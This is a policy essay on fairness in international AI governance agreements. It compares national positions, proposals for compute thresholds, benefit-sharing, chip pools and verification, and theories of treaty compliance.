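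China and Russia both oppose letting an outside authority tell them what to do, and Russia has said so more explicitly. According to 尚 and 谭, Russia's deputy ambassador argued that states should decide on controls nationally and that international dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Mottley would presumably welcome the say that consensus gives every state, but it would also let any one state block a decision.

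### Chip export controls

China's most concrete grievance is about American restrictions on chip sales. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has changed the limits several times since. American officials justified the restrictions on national security grounds, because the chips can support weapons design and military intelligence. In December 2022 China challenged the restrictions at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and accused the United States of abusing export controls. The United States replied that the WTO is not the right place to settle questions of national security.

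China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 affirmed the equal right of all countries to develop and use AI, and opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

Whether the controls are unfair depends largely on what AI chips are comparable to. If they are like other electronics, selling them to Germany but not to China treats like cases differently, and the controls look like an attempt to hold back a competitor. If they are more like material for weapons, few people would think that a country owes them to a military rival. Advanced chips have both civilian and military uses, so each government can choose the comparison that favours it. China also does not apply the principle of an open supply chain consistently.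 In April 2025 it began to require export licences for several rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

The dispute would affect the starting point of any agreement on compute. A freeze at present levels would lock in a Chinese total that American controls have helped to keep down. China could say that the freeze rewards the United States for restrictions that China never accepted. American negotiators could answer that an agreement should start from existing levels, and that lifting the controls first would let China build up its compute before the freeze began. Equal percentage changes would not settle this, because the two sides would still disagree about the baseline.

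### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China has also offered an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which Li proposed in July 2025. It launched in July 2026, the month of the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reported that Beijing used the conference to court the Global South with training, infrastructure and a bid for more influence over global governance. Some visitors were receptive. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to seize the technology's opportunities.

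Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO, which Dar praised at the Security Council as a concrete step towards AI "for good, and for all". In the same speech, he asked for inclusive forums with universal participation under UN auspices and warned against fragmented governance. These positions are somewhat awkward to combine, because WAICO is another forum, and one AI power initiated it outside the UN. Dar might reply that a forum that welcomes Pakistan is better than one that does not. Whether WAICO gives its members a fair say will depend on how they vote, who pays, and whether they can turn down a Chinese proposal.

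### Two refusals in Paris

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the February 2025 statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but they gave almost opposite reasons. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed it. The statement supported wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, international cooperation on governance, and attention to AI's energy use. It contained no limits on frontier models.

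Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He also said that reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies troubled the Trump administration. The second remark is a complaint about fairness, because it suggests that rules written in general terms would fall mostly on one country's companies. But Vance was explaining American policy as a whole, and he did not identify any sentence in the statement that the United States could not accept.

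The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Vance, by contrast, objected to too much governance. Some critics suspected that Britain was trying to please Washington. The prime minister's spokesperson denied knowing the American reasons.

Britain's later behaviour fits the reason it gave in 2025. In September 2026 the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards during its presidency of the G20, and in November Britain signed the more concrete Paris Call without the United States. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Britain had a different prime minister by then and the risks had become more prominent. Later American behaviour also fits the American explanation,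 as the same administration continued to reject global governance in almost the same words.

Neither country said the 2025 statement asked too much of it compared with other countries. The best-known refusals at AI summits are therefore weak evidence that unfair burden-sharing keeps countries out. They are better evidence that governments disagree about whether they want international rules at all.

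### From risk to access in New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 focused on frontier models and their potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 was mostly about who can use AI. Its signers supported affordable access to basic AI resources, training for workers, the use of AI in science and public services, and more efficient systems. They also welcomed several joint projects, including a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, which is meant to widen access to those resources, and a Global AI Impact Commons, which is meant to help countries copy applications that have worked elsewhere.

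The signers still called for secure and trustworthy AI and supported a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. But they treated safety as one of seven themes, relied mostly on voluntary measures led by industry, and did not require developers to test anything.

The change brought the summits closer to what many poorer countries had been asking for. It recognized need and the right to develop as standards of fairness, alongside responsibility for risk, but did not specify who owes what. The charter is voluntary, and no signer promised a particular amount of compute, money or training, so a country that receives nothing has no one to hold responsible.

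Nearly ninety countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration, about three times as many as at Bletchley. Britain had invited only a small group to Bletchley, whereas India set out to hold a large summit, so the higher number doesn't necessarily show that a fairer agenda attracted more participants. The declaration was also non-binding, so signing committed them to little. The United States endorsed it even though Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, said there that "we totally reject global governance of AI". A year earlier, the United States had refused to endorse the equally non-binding statement in Paris, so the absence of legal force can't fully explain why it endorsed this one. The lighter treatment of governance in New Delhi probably helped.

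The later Bridgetown summit partly reversed the shift by addressing safety and access together. Its hosts described it as an AI safety summit, but it mainly called for investment in poorer countries.

### Nigeria on climate and on AI

A government's public statements are good evidence of which arguments it expects its audience to accept. Delegates at the UN, for example, appeal to inclusion and development because most members of the General Assembly are developing countries. Public statements are much weaker evidence of what the government believes, since an official who wants cheap chips, foreign investment or a rival's failure can describe that interest as a principle. One check is whether the government uses the same standard on different subjects, especially where the standard would be inconvenient.

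Nigeria's positions on climate change, Security Council reform and AI are unusually easy to compare because its speech to the General Assembly covers all three. Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026) reproduces the relevant passages. On climate, Tinubu pointed out that Africa produces less than 4% of greenhouse gas emissions but suffers disproportionately. He asked for an energy transition that reflects "historical responsibility and capacity" and protects the right to development. He argued that finance should follow from equity and shared responsibility "rather than charity". On the Security Council, he demanded at least two permanent seats for Africa, with veto power for as long as the veto exists.

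When he spoke about AI, he used none of these arguments except, implicitly, the right to develop. He compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an assailant's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people. He then described Nigeria's investments in broadband and research and invited the world to work with its young people. In the passage on AI, he did not ask the countries that build frontier models to pay for the risks they create or to give Nigeria a seat where they make the rules.

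Simple self-interest doesn't fully explain the difference. Nigeria has no frontier developer, so a rule that made countries pay according to their responsibility for AI risk would cost it almost nothing and might bring in money. If Tinubu had only wanted the standard that brought Nigeria the most money, he could have repeated the climate argument almost word for word. He may have had another interest, such as attracting technology companies, which a speech about their dangers might discourage. Or he may have thought the cases differed because climate damage is already happening and AI has so far left less to repair.

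The right to develop is the only standard that appears in both passages. On climate, Tinubu rejected a "false choice" between development and climate action, and Nigeria's plan for net-zero emissions by 2060 keeps gas as a transitional fuel. On AI, he refused to let fear limit the country's technological future. If this pattern reflects Nigerian policy, the government would prefer an AI agreement that offered access with few conditions to one that compensated Nigeria but restricted what it could build. But the AI passage is only two paragraphs long, and Nigeria's position could be quite different in a negotiation with money at stake.

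Pakistan has been more consistent, but its consistency is harder to interpret. Since 2009 it has blocked negotiations in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. Its diplomats argue that banning only future production would freeze its disadvantage, because India has a larger stockpile. Dar's warning about setting the pace of AI follows the same logic, which Pakistan was already using in the nuclear talks. But Pakistan is behind in both fields, so it benefits in both from the principle that a freeze must not preserve an existing lead. Testing whether it holds the principle for its own sake would require a case in which a freeze would have protected Pakistan's own lead.

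## Proposals for sharing the burdens and benefits

The governments that asked for a say, access to AI or freedom to develop their own seldom described an agreement that would provide these things. Researchers and officials have drafted several such agreements since 2023. Some divide up the duties, while others offer money or technology to countries that accept duties.

### Duties above a compute threshold

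Regulating only the largest training runs is one way to place the burden of controlling risk on those who create it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals of this kind and drafts its own "conditional AI safety treaty". The treaty would ideally cover any developer, public or private, whose training run exceeded a set number of computing operations. Government AI safety institutes would test the model at intervals during its development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used so regulators could find the runs above the threshold.

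Developers above the threshold would have to commit staff time, accept delays and perhaps abandon some models, and their governments would pay for the institutes. A country without such a developer would have to do little beyond keeping track of the chips and cloud companies on its territory, and it would gain some protection from other countries' accidents. This arrangement fits the standard that burdens should follow responsibility for the risk, as far as compute measures risk. It also treats like cases alike, because the same threshold applies everywhere.

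The compute threshold determines who bears the burden. The international proposals in the review set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. One modern AI chip can perform 10²¹ operations in roughly a month, so the lowest threshold would cover university groups and start-ups in countries that are only beginning to build models. The highest would have affected few developers outside the largest companies when the proposals appeared.

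The threshold also has to fall over time. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, so a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly capable models from audits. If the compute needed for the same capability halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to 10²⁴ in a little over three years. A newcomer whose training run used 2 × 10²⁴ operations would then face audits that an earlier developer had avoided with a run of the same size. The newcomer's model would be more capable, so the cases are not really alike, but a government trying to catch up could easily feel that the rules had tightened just as it arrived.

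Some researchers object that compute is a poor proxy for risk, since the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern that may not hold. Scholefield and colleagues reply that the threshold is only an "initial filter" that selects models to audit, and the audit determines what happens to them. This answers the objection well for a large but harmless model, whose developer would continue after an audit, but not for a dangerous model below the threshold, which nobody would audit. The audits are also weak, and Britain's AI institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

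Because the audits are weak, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can stop it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who proposed the 10²¹ threshold, would make developers provide evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do. If the evidence is inconclusive, the public bears the risk under Righetti's assumption, while the developer is delayed under Miotti and Wasil's proposal. The conditional treaty is closer to Miotti and Wasil's proposal, because the institutes must be "convinced" that the risk is acceptable.

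The treaty does less to give countries a fair say. The institutes would set and revise the threshold, and those Scholefield and colleagues list are all in rich countries or the European Union. Some other proposals would reserve the largest training runs for a joint international laboratory, which could let its members share control of frontier AI as well as the costs. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory from the rules.

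### Lighter duties for poorer countries

In November 2025, a mostly Chinese group of experts wrote *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* for the World Internet Conference. The paper proposes varying countries' duties according to their development, technology and capacity to govern. It would also make leading developers responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models, and give people affected by the models a right to supervise this work.

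The scheme has two precedents. The UN climate convention puts countries on lists. Those on the main list took on extra duties to limit emissions, and the richest of them also had to help pay for action elsewhere. The WTO gives developing members "special and differential treatment", which includes more time to comply, more lenient rules and technical help. Members generally declare for themselves whether they are developing.

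An AI agreement that copied either method could give light duties to China, which has the second-largest share of compute. The climate lists date from 1992 and give China none of the extra duties. At the WTO, China calls itself a developing country, although it said in 2025 that it would not seek new special treatment in negotiations. Grading countries by technological capacity would put China near the top. The proposal includes both level of development and technological capacity but gives neither a weight, so China's duties could be light or heavy.

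Under the scheme, countries with advanced AI industries would bear the largest burden, and poorer countries would gain time and help. The World Internet Conference group reports that Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Relative to income per head, core AI hardware often costs African countries 10 to 30 times as much as it costs developed countries. The scheme accounts for capacity and need better than a uniform threshold would.

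Outright exemptions would still encourage careless developers to relocate to exempt countries. The group warns of a "barrel effect": a regulatory gap in one country puts all countries at risk, just as a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. An agreement could avoid this by applying the same safety tests to every frontier model and varying only who pays for them and how much help each country gets. A frontier laboratory in Nairobi would face the same tests as one in California but receive a subsidy. This seems the best version of the proposal, but it would disappoint a government that wanted fewer restrictions rather than lower costs.

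### Inputs, access and money

For a country without a frontier developer, the bigger question is usually what it would receive. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides benefit-sharing into three forms: giving countries the inputs for building AI, access to finished systems, and money.

The inputs to AI development are compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. They are much less useful separately than together. A government that receives chips but has no engineers can do little with them, and engineers often move abroad. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there in 2022.

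Subsidies, lower prices and models that anyone can download can all widen access to AI. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month worldwide. A year's subscription was more than a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, although some customers in rich countries would disguise their location to get the lower price. OpenAI has since introduced a cheaper plan, starting in India, which supports the objection to benefit-sharing proposals that competition will spread many of the benefits anyway. However, competition does much less for the third of the world's population without reliable internet access.

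The best-known proposal for sharing money is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Suppose the threshold were $1.2 trillion, which is 1% of a world output of $120 trillion, and companies gave away a tenth of the excess. A company with a profit of $1.8 trillion would exceed the threshold by $600 billion and give away $60 billion, while a company with a profit of $1 trillion would give nothing. The clause fits the standard that those who benefit should pay, but it provides no money until a company makes a larger profit than any company ever has.

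The promise costs a company little now because any payment is so remote, but the company might abandon it later for the same reason. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Dennis and colleagues suggest that companies are more likely to keep such promises if they are legally binding from the start. Another option is for a public body to buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. This would not depend on the companies' generosity, but someone would have to fund the purchase.

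Supporters of benefit-sharing want different things from it. Some want faster growth in poor countries, and others want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI for themselves. Frontier states may want allies, customers or support for their export controls. These motives can conflict even when everyone supports the same transfer. If a country comes to rely on American cloud services, for example, a development agency might welcome the growth and an American official might count the reliance as a success, but a minister who wanted independence would see a failure. Clare, Manning and Dennis's summary, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, adds that money gives recipients the most flexibility but may not address their wish to take part in developing AI.

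### Sharing benefits and sharing power

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that past benefit-sharing schemes rarely changed who held power. In global health, poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research and usually not received the resulting products in return. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect AI benefit-sharing to follow the same course while the United States and China use it to compete for influence.

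The two kinds of sharing can be told apart by what the recipient would have left if the giver stopped. Cloud credits would immediately become worthless. Chips in the recipient's own data centre would run for years, though the recipient might not be able to replace them. A downloaded model would keep working but would fall behind newer ones. Trained engineers would remain useful if they stayed. A vote on the rules differs from these benefits because it could help the recipient prevent the giver from stopping.

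Safety concerns make it harder to share AI without leaving recipients dependent on the developer. Dennis and colleagues recommend "structured access", in which people use a model through the developer's servers, as one way to limit misuse. The developer can then enforce rules and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. But this is also one of the arrangements that leave recipients most dependent. An open model gives recipients more control, but it gives the same control to anyone who wants to misuse it.

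Some models of AI competition suggest that sharing technology can also encourage a race. Suppose a trailing country would gain 100 from winning and would pay 15 to compete. With a 10% chance of winning, its expected gain is 10, so it stays out. If shared technology raises its chance to 30%, its expected gain is 30 and it competes. A payment that the country receives only if it stays out would discourage it from competing, but after the technology is shared, that payment would have to exceed the 15 it expects to net by competing. Money may therefore reduce risk better than technology does, although it does less for independence.

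Dennis and colleagues respond to the worry about dependence by calling for commitment and accountability mechanisms, since a frontier state could withdraw benefits that others had planned around. They do not claim that such mechanisms would be easy to build, and in 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's longstanding aid target of 0.7% of national income. Wiaterek and Snoeij look to bargaining power instead and ask whether India, which AI companies value as a market, could demand better terms for itself and others. Bargaining seems more promising than relying on goodwill, at least for countries with leverage.

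### Access in return for safety

Benefits can also be conditional on accepting safety rules. One proposal is modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. According to Dennis and colleagues, an AI version would form an alliance of countries committed to safe development and to keeping high-risk frontier models from non-members. The United States would share technology that it could have sold or kept, and members would accept limits on what they build and pass on in exchange for access.

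The International AI Organisation, which Robert Trager and others suggested in 2023, would rely on trade restrictions. Scholefield and colleagues describe how it would work. The organisation would set standards and certify governments, rather than companies, for complying with them. Governments would license firms to train models above a compute threshold, and cloud providers could refuse to serve unlicensed firms. To keep its certificate, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

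The trade rule makes staying out more expensive as more countries join. Suppose an uncertified country's companies sell AI products worth 100 abroad. If certified states buy 10 of that, the companies lose at most 10, and their government may decide that staying out is worth the loss. If certified states buy 80, the government will probably comply. The scheme therefore needs large markets from the start. The United States and China would provide the strongest incentive, but the European Union could start alone, because its AI Act already bars non-compliant systems from its market.

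Conditional access fits reciprocity well, since each member keeps the rules and trades with others that do the same. It fits equal status less well. A country that buys all its AI from certified states would have to join regardless of what it thought of the standards, and those who wrote them would in effect decide whether it could use AI. Pakistan warned about this kind of gatekeeping at the Security Council.

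Supporters can reply that countries already depend on foreign suppliers, and that published criteria are better than the suppliers' discretion. Recent American policy gives this reply some support. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips, and the Trump administration rescinded it four months later. Other governments had no vote on either decision. An organisation with general criteria, a right of appeal and help for poorer applicants would be fairer than this arrangement, though still not very fair if only a few states wrote the criteria.

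### Regional chip pools and UN finance

The Bridgetown summit in November 2026 was meant to close the gap between accelerating AI risks and many countries' capacity to deal with them, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Xinhua reported that participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies fund shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, to give countries a basic level of computing power. The main beneficiaries would be countries too small or too poor to make full use of a large data centre.

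Pooling chips can greatly reduce the number that countries need to buy. Suppose that each of ten countries needs 1,000 chips for five weeks a year. If each bought its own, they would need 10,000 chips in total, which would sit idle for most of the year, but they could instead take turns using a shared 1,000. The members would then have to agree on the order of turns and on whether to divide the time equally, by population or by need. They would also have to trust the host country, which could cut off the others in a dispute.

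A pool meets the standard of need and goes some way towards the right to develop. But chips are of limited use without reliable electricity, internet access and engineers, which is a reason to fund infrastructure and engineers' training at the same time. A poorly supervised pool could also help someone build something dangerous. That risk is manageable at a basic level of compute, because the operator could check what users were running and refuse very large training runs. A country that wanted to build its own frontier models would still need far more than the pool offered.

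*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that European and other "bridge powers" pool their compute, at their own expense, to build competitive frontier models without the United States or China. According to the plan, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than those two, but keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. The project would improve the standing of countries that could afford to join. Countries that could not, such as Barbados, would have three suppliers to choose from instead of two.

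The UN Secretary-General has reported to the General Assembly on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity in developing countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* draws on that report for several options:

- Development banks could set up special AI funds.
- They could also issue bonds to raise money for AI projects. Bondholders expect repayment, so somebody has to cover the cost later, and it could be the countries that the projects are meant to help.
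- Creditors could forgive part of a country's debt if it met agreed targets for building capacity. For example, a country that owed $100 million might have $10 million cancelled after training a certain number of engineers.
- Public and private investors could jointly finance computing centres.

All of these proposals direct support to those who need it, but they depend on contributors who may decline. A compulsory levy on frontier developers would better match burdens to responsibility, but governments would have to agree to impose it. Voluntary finance has the advantage that it can begin with whoever is willing to contribute.

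The sums pledged so far are small. Dennis and colleagues mention two pledges of about $100 million each. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI-driven development in Africa. In 2024 an American partnership promised $100 million for capacity-building and wider access to AI. Pledges are not always paid, and the American government has changed since then. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres asked for a $3 billion global fund. The two earlier pledges were for other programmes, and together they equal only about a fifteenth of that target. Governments were still describing the fund as a proposal in September 2026. Xinhua's report on the Bridgetown call gave no sum for the regional pools.

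### Limits that start with the United States and China

The campaign group PauseAI considers the United States and China the most important countries to bring into a treaty, followed by the European Union. The argument for starting with two countries is mostly practical, since these two have most of the world's AI compute and two governments can negotiate faster than 190. They would also bear nearly all of the restriction, which fits the standard of responsibility. Other countries would gain some safety and give up little at first, but they would have no say in how much safety they got or how long it lasted.

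The question of when such limits should end has received much less attention than the limits themselves. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a cap on training compute. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed. This is a wider group than the two leaders, but the difficulties would be similar. Better data and methods would continue to improve models under the cap.

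Finke argues that the conditions for raising the cap should, in order of importance, track the real level of risk, preserve each state's sovereignty, be easy to verify and have successful precedents. No simple condition meets all four criteria. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the final months preparing to race. A council of experts could follow the risk more closely, but governments might disagree with it and resent the loss of control. He therefore recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. A party could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

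Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a signatory that gave notice when building began could be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. He notes that the period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

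The end date makes the agreement fairer to countries that are behind, because it keeps a freeze from becoming permanent. The exit clause is harder to justify to them. In Finke's scenario, the "extraordinary" event that permits withdrawal is an outsider becoming able to do what the signatories already do. India, for instance, could reach the cap without breaking any promise, and the signatories could treat this as a reason to resume racing.

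The right to withdraw also benefits the leading country more. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, both countries would be released from the cap on the same day, and the United States would start with whatever lead it still had.

Defenders of a two-country start can say that other states would be free to join later and would lose nothing meanwhile. But that doesn't answer Mottley's objection to rules written by a small group, and Finke expects signatories to pressure the rest to sign. It would help if the first agreement expired on a fixed date and the next one were open to all from the start of negotiations. That would temporarily give up some fairness for speed.

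### Who has to admit the inspectors

Any limit on compute needs verification, and identical inspection rules can impose very different burdens. Suppose the four hypothetical parties from the earlier examples, A, B, C and D, have 75, 15, 8 and 2 large data centres. Each must run a national inspection office, which costs 5 units a year, and each visit costs another 0.1. With one visit per site, A receives more than 37 times as many visits as D and pays 12.5 units, while D pays 5.2. But A's income is 450 and D's is 50, so A spends under 3% of its income and D spends more than 10%. A could reasonably complain about intrusion, and D about cost.

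Each visit also exposes secrets, which differ from party to party. An American laboratory would worry that inspectors might learn its training methods. China might worry more about revealing which chips it has and how it got them, given American export controls. A country such as Malaysia, which hosts data centres for foreign companies, could have to admit inspectors because of models it neither built nor controls.

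Some verification methods are one-sided because of who makes the technology. Scholefield and colleagues discuss chips with built-in identifiers that would reveal their location, and reports from cloud companies about their customers. American companies design most of the leading AI chips and run the largest cloud services, so both methods could give the United States a clearer view of other countries than those countries would have of the United States. China is already suspicious of American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and remote shutdown functions in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied having installed any such functions.

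Most countries would neither inspect nor be inspected. Safety institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own jurisdiction, so Kenya or Chile would have to accept American and Chinese findings on trust. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could inspect instead, to reduce suspicion between states. If its members paid according to income and it recruited inspectors from every region, it could also address part of D's complaint and give countries without their own institutes some access to the evidence. It would help A less, because A would still have to open the most sites to inspection.

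Less intrusive verification methods are more feasible for now. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible, followed by remote sensing, on-site inspections and finally controls built into chips. Satellites and infrared cameras can find a data centre without anyone's permission, but they can't show what it is training, and few countries have good satellites or cameras.

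### Proposals, standards and backing

The ratings below are judgements about the proposals as their authors describe them, and the details could change several.

| Proposal | Responsibility for risk | Capacity to pay | Need | Fair say | Equal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Yes, roughly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Differentiated duties | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, on paper | Yes |
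| Sharing money or access | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Certification and trade limits | Partly | No | No | Depends who writes the standards | Depends who writes the standards |
| Regional chip pools | No | Partly | Yes | Depends who runs them | Partly |
| Voluntary UN finance | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| US–China limits first | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |

Compute thresholds have the most legal backing, but only within particular jurisdictions, and no state has signed a treaty that contains one. The European Union imposes extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a California law in force since January 2026 uses 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it in 2025.

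Benefit-sharing is supported by pledges from 2023 and 2024 and by commercial projects that companies would partly have undertaken anyway. A summit has endorsed the regional pools, and the UN fund has a target. The climate convention and the WTO agreements have nearly universal membership, but nobody has signed an AI agreement that grades safety duties in the same way. The International AI Organisation is only a proposal. The narrow US-China deal on AI incidents does not limit what either country may build.

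## Theories of why fairness would or would not affect compliance

Making these proposals fairer would improve compliance only if fairness is among the reasons governments keep their promises, and theorists disagree about whether it is. Thomas Franck thought governments feel obliged to follow rules they regard as legitimate. Other accounts attribute compliance to administrative ability, fear of punishment or self-interest, which leaves fairness a smaller and less direct role. These theorists wrote mainly about treaties, which legally bind the states that ratify them, unlike voluntary commitments on AI.

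### The pull of legitimate rules

Franck argued that governments are more inclined to comply with a rule when they believe its makers followed the right process. This matters more between states than within them, because there are few ways to force a state to comply. He listed four properties that make a rule seem legitimate: it is clear (determinacy), ceremony or long standing marks it as authoritative (symbolic validation), it treats like cases alike (coherence), and it follows from accepted rules about how states make rules (adherence).

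Clear rules encourage compliance by making violations more embarrassing. Most governments do not want to be seen openly breaking a recognised rule, so they try to reinterpret rules they find inconvenient, which is harder when a rule is precise. Franck's example is Nicaragua's case against the United States at the International Court of Justice in the 1980s. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction except over domestic matters, and had reserved the right to decide for itself which matters were domestic. State Department lawyers considered invoking this right but chose other arguments, presumably because hardly anyone would have believed that American support for armed rebels in Nicaragua was a domestic matter. After the Court rejected those arguments, however, the United States stopped taking part in the case and later ignored the judgment, so the clear rule affected the lawyers'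 choice of arguments much more than the government's conduct.

Franck also cited the psychologist Tom Tyler, who studied why people in American communities obey the law. Tyler described people who comply because they think the authorities have a right to make rules, whether or not they risk punishment. It is unclear how far this applies to governments, whose officials may respect international law personally but answer to leaders and voters who don't. If it does apply, Barbados's objection to rules written by a small group would also make Barbados less inclined to follow them.

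### Ambiguity, capacity and delay

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that governments generally mean to keep their agreements. They admit that nobody can prove either this or the opposite view, that governments keep agreements only when it suits them. They prefer their assumption because it helps people who want to improve compliance. In their view, deliberate violations are rare, and most apparent breaches come from ambiguous wording, lack of capacity, or the time that social and economic changes take.

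Ambiguity can remain even when officials are careful. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a missile defence system in space, while Congress insisted that tests conform to the traditional reading of the 1972 treaty on such systems. A legal unit in the Defense Department checked each proposed test against detailed internal rules. Those rules were secret, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. An AI company that sets its own risk thresholds and tests its own models against them may likewise apply its rules conscientiously without giving outsiders any reason to believe that it has.

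Capacity matters more for some promises than for others. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A promise to cut sulphur emissions is harder to keep, because power companies and drivers produce the emissions and the government needs a working regulator to control them. Most promises about frontier AI are of this harder kind, because private companies build the models. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the rest were developing countries that couldn't do so without technical help.

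In this account, distributive fairness can affect compliance even if no one cares about justice. If equal duties exceed what some members can do, lighter duties or technical help will improve compliance. Chayes and Chayes also suggest that where breaches are endemic, the original bargain probably failed to reflect the parties' interests. That covers many agreements that a weaker party would call unfair, but not one that served every party's interests and still gave most of the gains to one of them.

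Treaty members don't expect perfect compliance. They tolerate minor breaches that don't threaten the basic bargain, much as American police tolerate drivers who go perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit. How much they tolerate depends on how heavily they rely on one another. In an AI treaty, they might tolerate late reports but probably not a secret training run.

### Shallow promises and enforcement

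Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that governments mostly comply and that enforcement is rare, but they don't conclude that enforcement is unimportant. They imagine a school board member who counts mistakes at orchestra concerts. Orchestras whose rehearsals her district has cut by 75% make no more mistakes than the others, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked the possibility that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals switched to easier music.

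Governments also choose what to attempt. Downs and colleagues call an agreement deep if it requires states to depart far from what they would have done without it. In the terms used earlier, depth is the distance between a party's promise *p* and its expected behaviour *b*. A shallow agreement needs little enforcement because a state gains almost nothing by breaking it.

They illustrate this with two countries whose tariffs would be 100% without a treaty. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, this temptation grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. The only punishment for cheating is that the other country raises its tariffs again. Under their assumptions, the threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to punish forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

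Downs and colleagues argue that a violator must lose at least as much from punishment as it gained from the violation, even though proportionate retaliation might seem fair. In their words, fairness "must take a back seat to the correct disincentive". This remark is about the fairness of punishments, so it does not settle whether a fairer division of burdens would weaken the temptation to cheat. But their model implies that fair terms could not replace enforcement in a deep agreement.

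They also dispute that violations are mostly innocent. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, one Japanese and one Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%, which is hard to attribute to ambiguous wording. They also point out that governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s and strengthened the penalties at the same time. This fits their theory but doesn't prove it, because governments that had come to value trade more might have wanted both.

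Applied to AI, the theory implies that signers could keep most of today's commitments easily and that a real limit on training would need penalties. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose tamper-resistant devices for AI chips and assume that the threat of retaliation would deter detectable violations. But the threat only works if a country can carry it out. The United States could withhold chips from a violator, while a country with neither chips nor a large market could do very little to the United States.

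### Agreements that each party wants to keep

The economist Scott Barrett argues that, because no world government can make a state join an agreement or stay in it, an agreement survives only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better inside than outside and better by complying than by cheating. In his models of environmental treaties, when cooperation would bring large gains, each state is also strongly tempted to leave the effort to others, so agreements with many members tend to achieve little. Downs and colleagues quote his 1994 judgement that the Montreal Protocol "may not have increased global net benefits substantially" beyond what governments would have achieved without cooperating.

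On this account, paying a weaker party is worthwhile if the payment makes it better off inside the agreement than outside. A state that already gains 4 inside the agreement and would gain 3 outside should stay, whether the strongest member gains 5 or 500. Paying that state more would not affect its decision.

### A formula for disliking inequality

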